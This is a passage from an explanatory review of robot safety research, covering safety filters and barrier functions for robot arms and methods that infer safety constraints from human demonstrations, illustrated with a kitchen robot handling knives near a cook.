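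Ames and colleagues point out that such a filter also tolerates some error, because it drives the system back into the safe set if noise pushes it out. This helps when the boundary includes a margin, as the zone around the hand does, but much less when leaving the set already means an injury.

Some hazards depend on the order of events, which a distance cannot express. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes filters called *shields*, which an algorithm builds from written rules. The rules are in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One rule for the kitchen might be that the arm must never let go of a knife in the rack while the blade points up. The algorithm combines the rules with a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions to block. In the paper's experiments, shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones,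 and most of them learned better. But somebody has to write each rule, and the model has to show, at least approximately, which actions are unsafe.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs for these filters apply only to a model of the kitchen. If carrying a heavy casserole reduces the arm's braking deceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the arm's stopping distance from 1 m/s grows from 25 to 33 centimetres, and a filter designed for an empty gripper brakes 8 centimetres too late.

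The filter also protects only people it can detect, and it assumes a limit on how fast they move. A limit of 1.6 metres a second may be high enough for someone walking across the room but not for someone lunging for a falling cup. A limit high enough for the lunge would keep the arm still, or very slow, whenever anybody was near.

Finally, somebody has to specify the failure set. *When World Models Lie* (2026) lists a specified failure set and known dynamics among the typical assumptions behind the classical guarantees. A filter enforces a boundary far more strictly than a penalty does, but like a cost function it covers only the harms it was given. Several projects have therefore tried to obtain the failure set from people's judgements or from images.

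### Barriers taught by users

*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a system that lets users teach the barrier function. It needs examples of safe and unsafe states, and the safe ones come from ordinary demonstrations. Users should not have to demonstrate an injury, so for the unsafe ones they show "near-dangerous" states, which the robot would have to pass through before it could do harm. For example, a person moves an arm around a stationary robot to show how close is too close.

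A neural network learns a function h that is positive for the safe examples and negative for the near-dangerous ones. When the robot acts, SECURE draws a batch of actions from the learned policy and uses a model of the robot's movement to discard those that would make h fall too fast. It then averages the rest, which usually keeps the robot heading towards its goal. If too few safe actions remain, it searches more widely.

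In one test, a real robot arm cut food with a knife while one of the researchers reached into its path. The team recorded 450 safe and 450 near-dangerous states, then ran each method ten times. Behaviour cloning and a form of inverse reinforcement learning both let the knife reach the person's arm in all ten runs. With SECURE, the knife never reached the arm. The robot paused for the arm, then carried on cutting, and it completed the task in nine of the ten runs.

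Ten runs are too few to show that a knife is safe. If the true rate of contact were one in four, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no contact in ten runs. A simulated test suggests that some errors are likely. The team trained a barrier network on 1,600 correctly labelled states of a simple system whose true barrier they knew, and it still classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe.

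Yang and colleagues also tested SECURE with 12 volunteers, who taught a robot to set down a cup of coffee and showed it which arm positions and cup angles they considered unsafe. The volunteers later fetched a book while the robot served the coffee. When the policy had learned from the whole group, they tended to give better safety ratings to barriers trained on one person's examples than to barriers trained on everyone's, but the differences were not statistically significant. One participant said that a personal barrier matched their comfort zone exactly. Another said that with a shared barrier, "it felt like the robot was aiming the coffee cup to my face". Every version used a barrier, so the ratings cannot show whether having one made people feel safer.

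The robot was also paused while the volunteers marked unsafe positions, so their examples show how close is too close to a stationary robot. A person might want more room when the robot is moving. SECURE partly compensates by limiting how fast h may fall. Yang and colleagues describe its safety as empirical rather than absolute.

### Failures learned from images

People can instantly recognise some failures that an engineer would find hard to describe in terms of positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. A spill is obvious in a photograph, but if the arm has just yanked up the closed end of the bag, the spill may be inevitable before any sweets are visible.

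Their *latent safety filter* learns both the failure set and the tube. A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change that state. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier learns to reproduce the labels from the latent states. The classifier's output is the margin ℓ. Reinforcement learning then approximates V by trying actions inside the world model, so this stage causes no real spills.

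A simulated task shows the difference between the two sets. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recording, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

The original policy toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs, although its reward penalised this. With the latent filter, the rate fell to 20%, and the robot completed the task in all the other runs. The team also tried a filter based on a constrained Markov decision process, which blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot toppled blocks in 28% of runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced this to 22%, but the robot then left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

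For the real bag, the team recorded 1,300 sequences with a Franka arm, a common research robot with seven joints. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag cleanly in 150, and spilled sweets in 150. The team then trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so that it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter, often most of the bag, and in 26.4% with it. Three of the four spills with the filter involved a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which dropped one Skittle in one of 15 runs both with and without it.

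The same filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours but not from two kinds of M&M's bags. With one of those two, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model recognised the M&M's bags but mispredicted how they would move, because they were stiffer and their contents differed in weight. They also say that their system has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and V may all contain errors.

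The filter also cannot avoid an outcome that the world model cannot predict, so the training data must include some failures. Researchers can safely record 150 spills of sweets, but not 150 spills of boiling water onto a person.

Later papers address some of these weaknesses. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure with an image while the robot is in use, instead of setting it during training. *When World Models Lie* makes the filter more cautious as the world model's predictions prove less accurate. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid, but for the more traditional purpose of avoiding obstacles.

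### A barrier around an existing model

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are expensive to retrain, so a filter that works with an already trained model is attractive. *VLSA* presents one called AEGIS. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to get in the way, based on the instruction and the scene. Other software locates that object with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and a control barrier function keeps the two apart by changing the VLA's commands as little as possible. The correction takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

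The team tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs with everyday objects placed in the robot's way. With full control of the gripper's position and angle, the share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. The success rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because knocking things over often makes the robot fail its task. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter can push the arm into positions that the VLA rarely saw in training, such as unusually high above the table, and the VLA may not be able to recover. The team also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm but published only videos of those runs, without success or collision rates.

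*VLSA* includes a proof that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the system picks the right object and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Even so, 31% of the filtered runs involved a collision. The software sometimes chose the wrong object, misplaced it or underestimated its size. The barrier also does not cover the rest of the arm, so an elbow can still hit something.

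AEGIS identifies the obstacle only once, which is a serious limitation around people. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested what happens when obstacles move. They found that one small part of a VLA's network reliably indicates which object the robot is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads this signal at every step, treats everything else as an obstacle and tracks its movement. They compared KNOWS with an AEGIS-style filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. The table gives the share of simulated runs with a collision, averaged over four groups of tasks.

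| Filter | Still obstacle near the target | Still obstacle in the path | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 77% | 76% |
| Position fixed at the start | 18% | 24% | 71% |
| KNOWS, updated at every step | 24% | 31% | 27% |

With moving obstacles, the filter that never updated was barely better than no filter. KNOWS did much better, but there were still collisions in more than a quarter of runs, even though the test was fairly easy. Each obstacle moved in a straight line for 1.5 seconds, more slowly than the arm could move, and then stopped. Like AEGIS, KNOWS protects only against collisions with the gripper.

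### Freezing, and stopping in the wrong place

A common objection to filters is that they can make a robot useless. A filter has to block any action it cannot verify as safe, and if it blocks enough of them, the robot stands still. This may also reduce safety, because a household might switch off a filter that keeps interrupting the washing-up, much as people tampered with safety devices in factories.

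*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured how often filters rejected safe actions in a simulated maze. A planner used a world model to steer a ball to a goal, past a block that changed position between runs. Sensors reported the ball's position and speed, but only the camera showed the block. The ball braked whenever a filter rejected an action. To make the filters comparable, the team set each one to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

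Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. A filter that read the world model's latent state prevented most collisions, but it stopped the ball short in 61% of runs with a reachable goal and cut the goals reached to 39%. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, which did not require it to keep track of the block, so the filter could not distinguish scenes with the block in different places. It could therefore reject the dangerous actions only by rejecting many safe ones.

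Using a separate network, trained only on safety labels, to process the filter's images fixed the problem. The ball again reached 72% of the goals, and only 7% of runs ended in a collision. Filtering therefore need not cause freezing, at least in a simple maze. Adding the safety labels to the world model's own training did not help, and the ball then reached only 32% of the goals.

The filter that could not detect the block still met the 2% target overall, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazardous actions that involved the block. A robot detects people mainly through its cameras, which makes a cook more like the block than like the walls. A filter with an excellent average could therefore still fail mostly around people.

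Sudden interventions can be disruptive even when the robot does not freeze. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that latent filters may cause abrupt jumps in a robot's movement, which could spill soup it is holding. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces sudden switches with gradual corrections and tests them on the Skittles task. Its method can score thousands of possible actions in about 10 milliseconds, fast enough to look for a safe action close to the one the policy chose.

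A harder objection to answer is that stopping can itself do harm, for example by leaving a hand trapped against the counter or a knife pointing up from the open dishwasher. Mootz and colleagues could treat braking as safe in the maze because a ball at rest hits nothing.

In theory, a filter can handle this, because its backup policy can do more than stop the robot. Mootz and colleagues count a state as recoverable only if the backup policy can get from it to a resting state without a failure and then stay at rest safely. A designer could exclude any state with an exposed blade from the acceptable resting states. The filter would then let the arm pick up a knife only if the backup policy could put the knife away whatever the cook did in the meantime.

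That is a much stronger requirement than being able to brake. Stopping from 1 metre a second takes half a second, but putting a knife in a drawer may take five seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres a second can cross 8 metres. A filter designed for the worst case might never let the arm touch a knife while anyone is at home. Someone would also have to specify which resting states are acceptable for knives, hot pans and everything else the arm might hold. None of the experiments described here tested a stop that could hurt somebody. When KNOWS finds no safe action, it makes an emergency stop.

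## Inferring the unwritten constraint from safe demonstrations (from 2018)

A safety filter needs a failure set, and people often act as if they have one in mind. Suppose a person carrying a knife from the dishwasher to the drawer can walk straight past the cook in 4 seconds or go round either side of the table in 6. If they go round ten times in a row, they probably have a reason to avoid the direct route. *Inverse constraint learning*, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, automates this reasoning. When an expert passes up a more rewarding way to do a task, the algorithm infers that a constraint forbids it.

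Inverse reinforcement learning would explain the same detours by a lower reward in that part of the room. Inverse constraint learning usually takes the reward as given and infers only what is off limits, because many combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues explain. Separating the constraint from the reward is useful because people change tasks more often than they change their idea of danger. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that a kitchen helper should not break plates, whatever its task.

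### What a cheaper path must have violated

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, treat the inference as a logic puzzle. They assume that the demonstrator obeys every constraint and otherwise takes the cheapest path, or close to it. Their program knows what a path costs, how the robot can move, and where the task starts and ends. It works in three steps:

1. Generate many other paths between the same start and goal that the robot could physically follow and that cost less than the demonstration.
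2. Divide the space into cells. Mark every cell on a demonstrated path as safe, and require every cheaper path to contain at least one unsafe cell.
3. Search for ways to label all the cells that meet these requirements. A cell that is unsafe in every possible labelling must really be unsafe.

Suppose the direct route to the drawer crosses three cells that neither detour touches. The detours show only that at least one of the three is unsafe, which leaves seven of the eight possible labellings. If the same person later carries a knife through the two outer cells on another errand, the middle one must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues speed up this inference by changing only a small part of a demonstrated path at a time, so that as few cells as possible could explain why the person avoided the altered path.

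They also prove that the method can identify only the outer layer of an unsafe region. To prove that a cell is unsafe, the program needs a path that scores better than the demonstration and on which every other cell is known to be safe, so the unsafe cell must lie within one time step of a safe one. For an arm that moves at up to 1 metre a second and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, this layer is at most 10 centimetres deep. Identifying the whole layer would be enough to keep the arm out, because the arm could not jump across it in one step. In the experiments, however, the program could usually prove only a small part of the region unsafe. Along a long straight edge, for example, every shorter path passes through more than one cell of the region, so the program cannot prove that any particular cell is unsafe.

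One test used a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe region, which allows about 34 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations narrowed these to 256, and adding the paths that scored better on the task's objective left only 3. More demonstrations would not have helped, because no task had a better-scoring path through just one of the two cells still in doubt. To get a more complete map, Chou and colleagues added a preference for smooth regions. This recovered a U-shaped region exactly in another test, but a map made this way is not guaranteed to be correct. They consider the division into cells the method's largest shortcoming, because it scales poorly with the number of variables.

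### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the logic puzzle with probabilities. They borrow the model behind maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which an expert takes each path with a probability proportional to e^(−cost), where the cost is the negative of the reward. If each second costs 1 and nothing is off limits, the chance that the person takes the direct route to the drawer is

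e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + e^(−6) + e^(−6)) = 0.79

The chance of a detour is 0.21, so the chance of ten detours in a row is about 2 in 10 million. If a constraint rules out the direct route, every demonstration must take one of the two detours, so ten detours in a row are certain. The constraint therefore makes the demonstrations about 5 million times as likely.

The ten detours still do not show which point on the direct route is off limits. Forbidding the spot beside the cook removes that route, but so does forbidding any other spot that only the direct route crosses. Each of these constraints makes the demonstrations equally likely. The difference matters once the cook moves, because a robot that has learned to avoid a particular floor tile will keep avoiding it while it carries the knife past the cook's new position. Scobee and Sastry's method can also forbid a feature, such as being within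 50 centimetres of a person, but an engineer has to supply that feature.

In general, the most likely constraint is the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated path. Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature. After each addition, the program compares the paths it now predicts with the demonstrated ones, and it stops when the match barely improves. They prove that this method removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set with the same number of constraints.

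With few demonstrations, the method can infer a constraint that doesn't exist. If the person likes both detours equally, three demonstrations have a one in four chance of all going round the same side of the table. The program would then forbid the other side as well, because doing so improves the match by far more than the threshold Scobee and Sastry used. With ten demonstrations, that chance falls to 1 in 512. False constraints also became rarer in their tests as the number of demonstrations increased.

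The main test used a simulated grid of 81 squares and 100 demonstrations by a program that obeyed hidden constraints. The method found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the program would rarely have made that move even without the ban. The method misses any hazard that the demonstrator had no reason to approach. For example, people putting dishes away don't leave knives on the floor, but the likelihood calculation treats this as weak evidence of a ban, because leaving knives there would only slow them down. A robot with a different task, such as clearing the counter as fast as possible, might put the knives on the floor because it is quicker.

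The two methods differ when avoiding a hazard takes no extra time or effort. If loading a knife blade-up takes exactly as long as loading it blade-down, Chou and colleagues' method learns nothing from a person who always chooses blade-down, because blade-up is not faster. Scobee and Sastry's method would detect the pattern, since ten such choices in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,024. But it would just as quickly forbid putting mugs away with their handles to the left if the demonstrator habitually put them to the right.

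Scobee and Sastry also tested their method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares. The program first learned a reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. It then correctly inferred that something stood in the middle, but it marked only some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three others.

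Later work removed several of the method's restrictions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to systems in which the same action can have different results. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) adapts it to continuous movement, partly so that programs can infer constraints directly from how people move. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's likelihood but uses a neural network to estimate whether each action is allowed.

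### A contest between policy and constraint

With a neural network, the temptation to forbid everything unfamiliar is even greater, because the network can draw a boundary of any shape. Kim and colleagues counter it with demonstrations of many different tasks. Their method is a game between a policy, which tries to earn more than the expert, and a constraint, which tries to show that the policy is less safe than the expert. For one task, it goes as follows:

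1. Start with any candidate constraint c.
2. Use constrained reinforcement learning to find the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost J(π, c) is no higher than the expert's.
3. Choose a new constraint under which the policies found so far cost as much as possible compared with the expert.
4. Repeat, and keep the constraint that works best on demonstrations set aside for checking.

If a policy earns more reward by cutting past the cook, the next constraint will penalise that route, and the learner has to search for another. Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, but not that the expert is optimal.

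With a single task, the game still has a bad solution, which is to forbid every state the expert did not visit. Kim and colleagues extend the game to many tasks by training a separate policy for each task and making all of them obey the same constraint. A constraint that bans the far side of the kitchen might fit a demonstration of unloading the dishwasher, but not one of fetching a pan from there.

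The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but every step inside one counted as a violation, and the learner never saw the walls. Each of the ten tasks had a different combination of start and goal. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work either. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks together roughly reproduced the maze, and the resulting policies matched the expert's reward and violations.

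To recover a constraint exactly in the general case, Kim and colleagues require as many different experts as there are combinations of state and action, each acting at the limit of what the constraint allows. For a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, that means 400 experts. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result. If tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, a limited number of them is enough to make the robot nearly as safe as the experts on average over tasks. That number grows with the square of the task's length. A robot that is safe on average can also still be dangerous on one task, such as putting away knives.

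### Mixing safe behaviour

All three methods require a known reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, which works without one. It needs only safe demonstrations and relies on a simple property of averages.

Suppose an engineer has chosen two features: the seconds a robot spends near a person and the seconds it spends holding a blade. The true cost is a weighted sum of the two, but nobody knows the weights w₁ and w₂ or the limit d. One demonstrator averages 2 seconds near people and 10 seconds with a blade, and another averages 6 and 4. Both are safe, so

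2w₁ + 10w₂ ≤ d

6w₁ + 4w₂ ≤ d

A robot that copies each demonstrator in half of its runs averages 4 seconds near people and 7 with a blade. Its expected cost is 4w₁ + 7w₂, halfway between the two demonstrators' costs. Neither of their costs exceeds d, so the average cannot exceed it either. The same argument works for any number of demonstrators, any proportions and any number of constraints. It doesn't require knowing the weights, the limit or the demonstrators' reasons.

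The feature totals of all mixtures form a region with flat sides, and each side is a linear constraint. CoCoRL passes these constraints to an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm, which can look for the best policy for a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest region anyone can certify as safe from the demonstrations without further assumptions. The region even excludes a policy with 2 seconds near people and 4 seconds with a blade, because the proof allows for negative weights.

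The guarantee covers every policy with the right feature totals, even if the policy doesn't alternate between demonstrators. Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, it therefore fails for blades held near people unless the engineer adds a feature for holding a blade near a person. The limit also applies to expected cost, so it has all the weaknesses of an average.

Kim and colleagues object that a robot confined to mixtures of earlier behaviour cannot meaningfully generalise and may do very badly at a new task. This limitation is acceptable if the robot has to be safe from the start, but it means CoCoRL needs varied demonstrations to be useful.

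Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in simulated grids of 100 squares, where constraints limited how often a program could enter certain squares. CoCoRL consistently found safe policies, including after changes to the goals and to how reliably the program moved. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning broke the limits, even though one of them was given the demonstrators' rewards. In a simulated road junction, CoCoRL was again safe but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When it found no suitable policy within the certified region, it fell back on a controller that stopped before the junction. The cars trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and did not keep safe distances.

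### Is a special method necessary?

These failures have a mathematical explanation. Under a limit on expected cost, the best policy may have to be a mixture, like the kitchen arm's policy of rushing one task in five. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers only a reward from behaviour. A penalty of about 263 points per hit makes the arm's fast and slow policies equally good, so the mixture is optimal, but so is rushing every time, which causes four times the permitted number of hits. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return makes an unsafe policy optimal.

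Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that plain inverse reinforcement learning, without the extra loop that adjusts a multiplier, often suffices on simulated control tasks. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that bad cases exist. If the constraint forbids something outright and the robot can still do its task, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a constraint. The grids were harder because they allowed a certain number of visits.

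A new task tests a learned penalty more severely. At the junction, the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning violated the constraint substantially more often when the task changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. Kim and colleagues avoid this by keeping the constraint the same across tasks but letting the multiplier vary.

### Demonstrations from people at a keyboard

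Most of these experiments used demonstrations from programs that already knew the constraint. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), people instead steered simulated robots with a keyboard, producing 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym.

Their method, SafeQIL, responds to a problem with the neural network in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. That network estimates the probability that each step is safe, and the program multiplies these estimates to rate the whole path. A path of 100 steps, each rated 99% safe, is rated 37% safe. A single doubtful step can give the whole path a low rating even if the robot recovers immediately, which may make the policy too cautious. In other cases, a large reward can outweigh real doubt about a step.

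SafeQIL evaluates each state separately, without an explicit constraint. A network estimates how likely each state is to come from the demonstrations. The robot earns the ordinary task reward in familiar states and mostly receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones, which grows as the state becomes less familiar. Training also discourages estimates of future reward that are higher for an unfamiliar state than for a comparable demonstrated one. A robot that has strayed can therefore earn more reward by returning to familiar states.

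The table gives the average reward and safety cost per run. VICRL is a competing method that estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. The "no constraint" column gives the results for a standard program that maximises only reward.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 27.5, cost 49 | 21.9, cost 63 | 5.3, cost 34 | 11.4, cost 0 |
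| Drive in a circle | 58.8, cost 392 | 26.3, cost 5 | 27.1, cost 29 | 24.3, cost 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5, cost 299 | −14.1, cost 35 | −3.8, cost 70 | 14.1, cost 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5, cost 245 | −9.1, cost 56 | −0.6, cost 57 | 7.5, cost 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 92% lower than the unconstrained program's. VICRL was as safe or safer in three tasks, but its reward collapsed in two of them. In the goal-reaching task, its cost was higher than the unconstrained program's.

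People incurred no cost in any task and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four. SafeQIL had 40 perfectly safe demonstrations of each task but still produced policies with average costs of 29 to 70. Its results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 73 for cost in the button-pressing task. Reducing violations by three-quarters may be an advance for a simulated car, but not for a robot arm near a cook.

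### Imagining the better-paid alternative

SafeQIL also tries out its half-trained policies in the simulator, so it makes many of its mistakes there. *Offline* constraint inference learns from recordings alone. A prominent example is ICSDICE (Quan et al., 2024). *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes it as using expert demonstrations together with recordings of other policies that may have broken the constraint. It looks for behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's and infers from it what must be unsafe. Training ICSDICE poses no risk itself, but collecting the second set of recordings could involve a robot behaving dangerously near people.

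Zhang and colleagues try to do without those recordings. Their method, CF-KKT, returns to the idea in Chou and colleagues' 2018 paper but imagines the better-paid behaviour with a learned model:

1. Train a network on the safe demonstrations to predict how each action changes the state.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, change the actions at random, and use the network to predict what would have happened.
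3. Estimate the reward for the imagined steps, plus what the robot could still earn afterwards. Make the same estimate for the expert's own actions.
4. If the imagined behaviour earns more, train a second network to rate it as unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works under ideal conditions. If the imagined steps were all safe, an optimal expert would have taken them and then continued in the best safe way, because the total reward would have been higher. The expert did not, so at least one of the steps must break the constraint. The comparison includes later reward because a robot can often gain for a moment by getting into a bad position.

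The "KKT" in CF-KKT stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. If a small change to an optimal path would increase the reward, a constraint must be blocking that change, and the path must run along the constraint's boundary. The method uses an approximate version of these conditions to help locate the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately each method inferred the unsafe region in four simulated mazes. They divided the area shared by the inferred and true regions by the total area the two covered. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. A planner using CF-KKT's maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in unsafe areas, compared with 14% to 21% using ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, the planner spent up to 6% of its time there because it sometimes cut across corners.

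The harder tests used simulated walking and running robots with hidden limits on speed, position or joint movement. The table shows how many steps out of 1,000 broke the limit, averaged over ten training runs. In the last column, CF-KKT had to use a neural network's estimate of the reward instead of the true formula.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT, estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
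| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the true reward, CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every robot, although it learned the constraint only from safe behaviour. It did best on the ant with a speed limit, where the reward directly encourages breaking the limit. This is consistent with the method, which can detect a constraint only if breaking it increases the reward. But the walker also earned reward for speed, and it still broke its limit in 7% of steps.

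The claim that CF-KKT needs no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To train the final policies, Zhang and colleagues used the mixed recordings for CF-KKT as well, after removing every step that the learned constraint classified as unsafe, to keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair. A team without such recordings would have to train the policy another way. Zhang and colleagues also list as a limitation that the learned model may be wrong about behaviour far from the demonstrations.

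### When the reward is wrong

The last column of the table gives CF-KKT's results with an estimated reward, which tests the assumption that engineers know the reward. CF-KKT had more violations on every robot with the estimate, and on two of the five it did worse than ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues lessened the problem by also training the estimate to match how the true reward changes from one state or action to the next. The ant then kept to its forward speed limit slightly better than with the true reward, but three of the other four robots still had more violations. More importantly, this remedy requires the true reward formula, so it would not help someone who does not have it.

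The route to the drawer shows how strongly the inference depends on the reward. An engineer who times the direct route at 4 seconds finds overwhelming evidence for a constraint. But suppose people have to step over a dog on the way, which makes the route as unattractive as an 8-second route. An unconstrained person would then take a detour 94% of the time, and ten detours in a row would have a probability of 52%, so the same recordings would be almost no evidence of a constraint. The engineer's program would still forbid the direct route, because its reward doesn't account for the dog.

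Mistakes of this kind make a robot too cautious, at least at first. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the engineer underestimates the reward for taking a hazardous shortcut, that low estimate is enough to explain why nobody takes it, and the program has little evidence that the shortcut should be forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry's experiment with walkers suggests a partial solution in which the reward is learned from people in a similar situation without the hazard. In a kitchen, researchers could compare how people carry spoons with how they carry knives. If people walk past the cook with a spoon but go around with a knife, neither the length of the route nor the dog can explain the difference. Somebody would still have to guess which comparisons are worth making.

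### When the expert is slow or careless

People also take detours because they are tired, distracted or in no hurry. Chou and colleagues allow for this by treating a route as certainly unsafe only if it is quicker than the best safe route could be. If a person's route may take up to 50% longer than the best safe one, a 6-second detour shows only that the best safe route takes at least 4 seconds. The direct route takes 4 seconds, so the program can no longer tell whether it is safe.

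They tried a milder allowance on demonstrations from people who steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. The program treated paths with less than 90% of the cost of the person's path as definitely unsafe, and those with between 90% and 100% as possibly unsafe. As they had expected, the resulting map had the largest error in any of their experiments. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a simulated expert's actions, their method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but the policy it trained was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

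Random noise is an easy test, however, because the errors it adds go in every direction, whereas a person can be consistently slow or consistently prefer one side of the room. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's goal-reaching task, the people earned 11.4 points and the unconstrained program earned 27.5. Part of that gap must come from avoiding hazards, but part may come from steering with a keyboard. A method that assumes near-optimal experts would attribute the whole gap to the constraint.

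A careless expert causes the reverse problem. Scobee and Sastry's method never chooses a constraint that any demonstration breaks. If the person walks straight past the cook with a knife even once, the method cannot infer a rule against doing so, however many other demonstrations avoid it. Researchers therefore have to remove unsafe demonstrations first, so somebody must already be able to recognise them. CoCoRL also requires safe demonstrations. Kim and colleagues require only that the robot be about as safe as the expert, so a robot trained on careless people can be careless too.

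None of the experiments described here ran on a physical robot. In three of them, people provided the demonstrations by walking around an obstacle, steering a simulated car or pressing keys. They were always avoiding objects or marked areas. Nobody has yet used these methods to infer how people carry a knife past someone else.

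## What the inferred constraint describes (2025)

Suppose researchers recorded people carrying knives through a kitchen, and a program inferred that a moving blade must stay at least 30 centimetres from anyone else. Until 2025, researchers commonly read such an inferred constraint as the demonstrators' own idea of danger. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* argues that constraints often belong to the environment, as a speed limit applies to every vehicle, so those learned with one robot can apply to others. Its experiments applied a constraint learned with a simulated four-legged robot to a simple point robot and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes similar tests. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) aims to reuse a constraint learned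 with one object for objects that move differently.

In 2025 Qadri and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the program instead recovers the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all states from which the demonstrator could no longer guarantee avoiding harm. Part of the 30 centimetres may therefore be the distance the demonstrators needed to stop, and a robot with different brakes needs a different distance.

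### Why safe behaviour reveals the tube

The proof starts from the fact that a policy guaranteed to avoid the failure set also avoids its tube, and vice versa. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the tube never fails. Once a policy enters the tube, failure is possible whatever it does next, so a policy guaranteed never to fail must stay out. "Never hit the person" and "never be too close and too fast to stop" therefore allow the same policies, and the same policy is best under both. As a result, no one can tell from recordings of safe behaviour which rule the demonstrator had in mind.

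The theorem shows that the program ends up with the second rule. It covers a version of inverse constraint learning in which the learner and the expert both act slightly at random, so that each occasionally takes even an unattractive route. A single round is enough:

1. Start with a constraint that allows everything. The learner ignores danger and, because of the randomness, has some chance of visiting every state.
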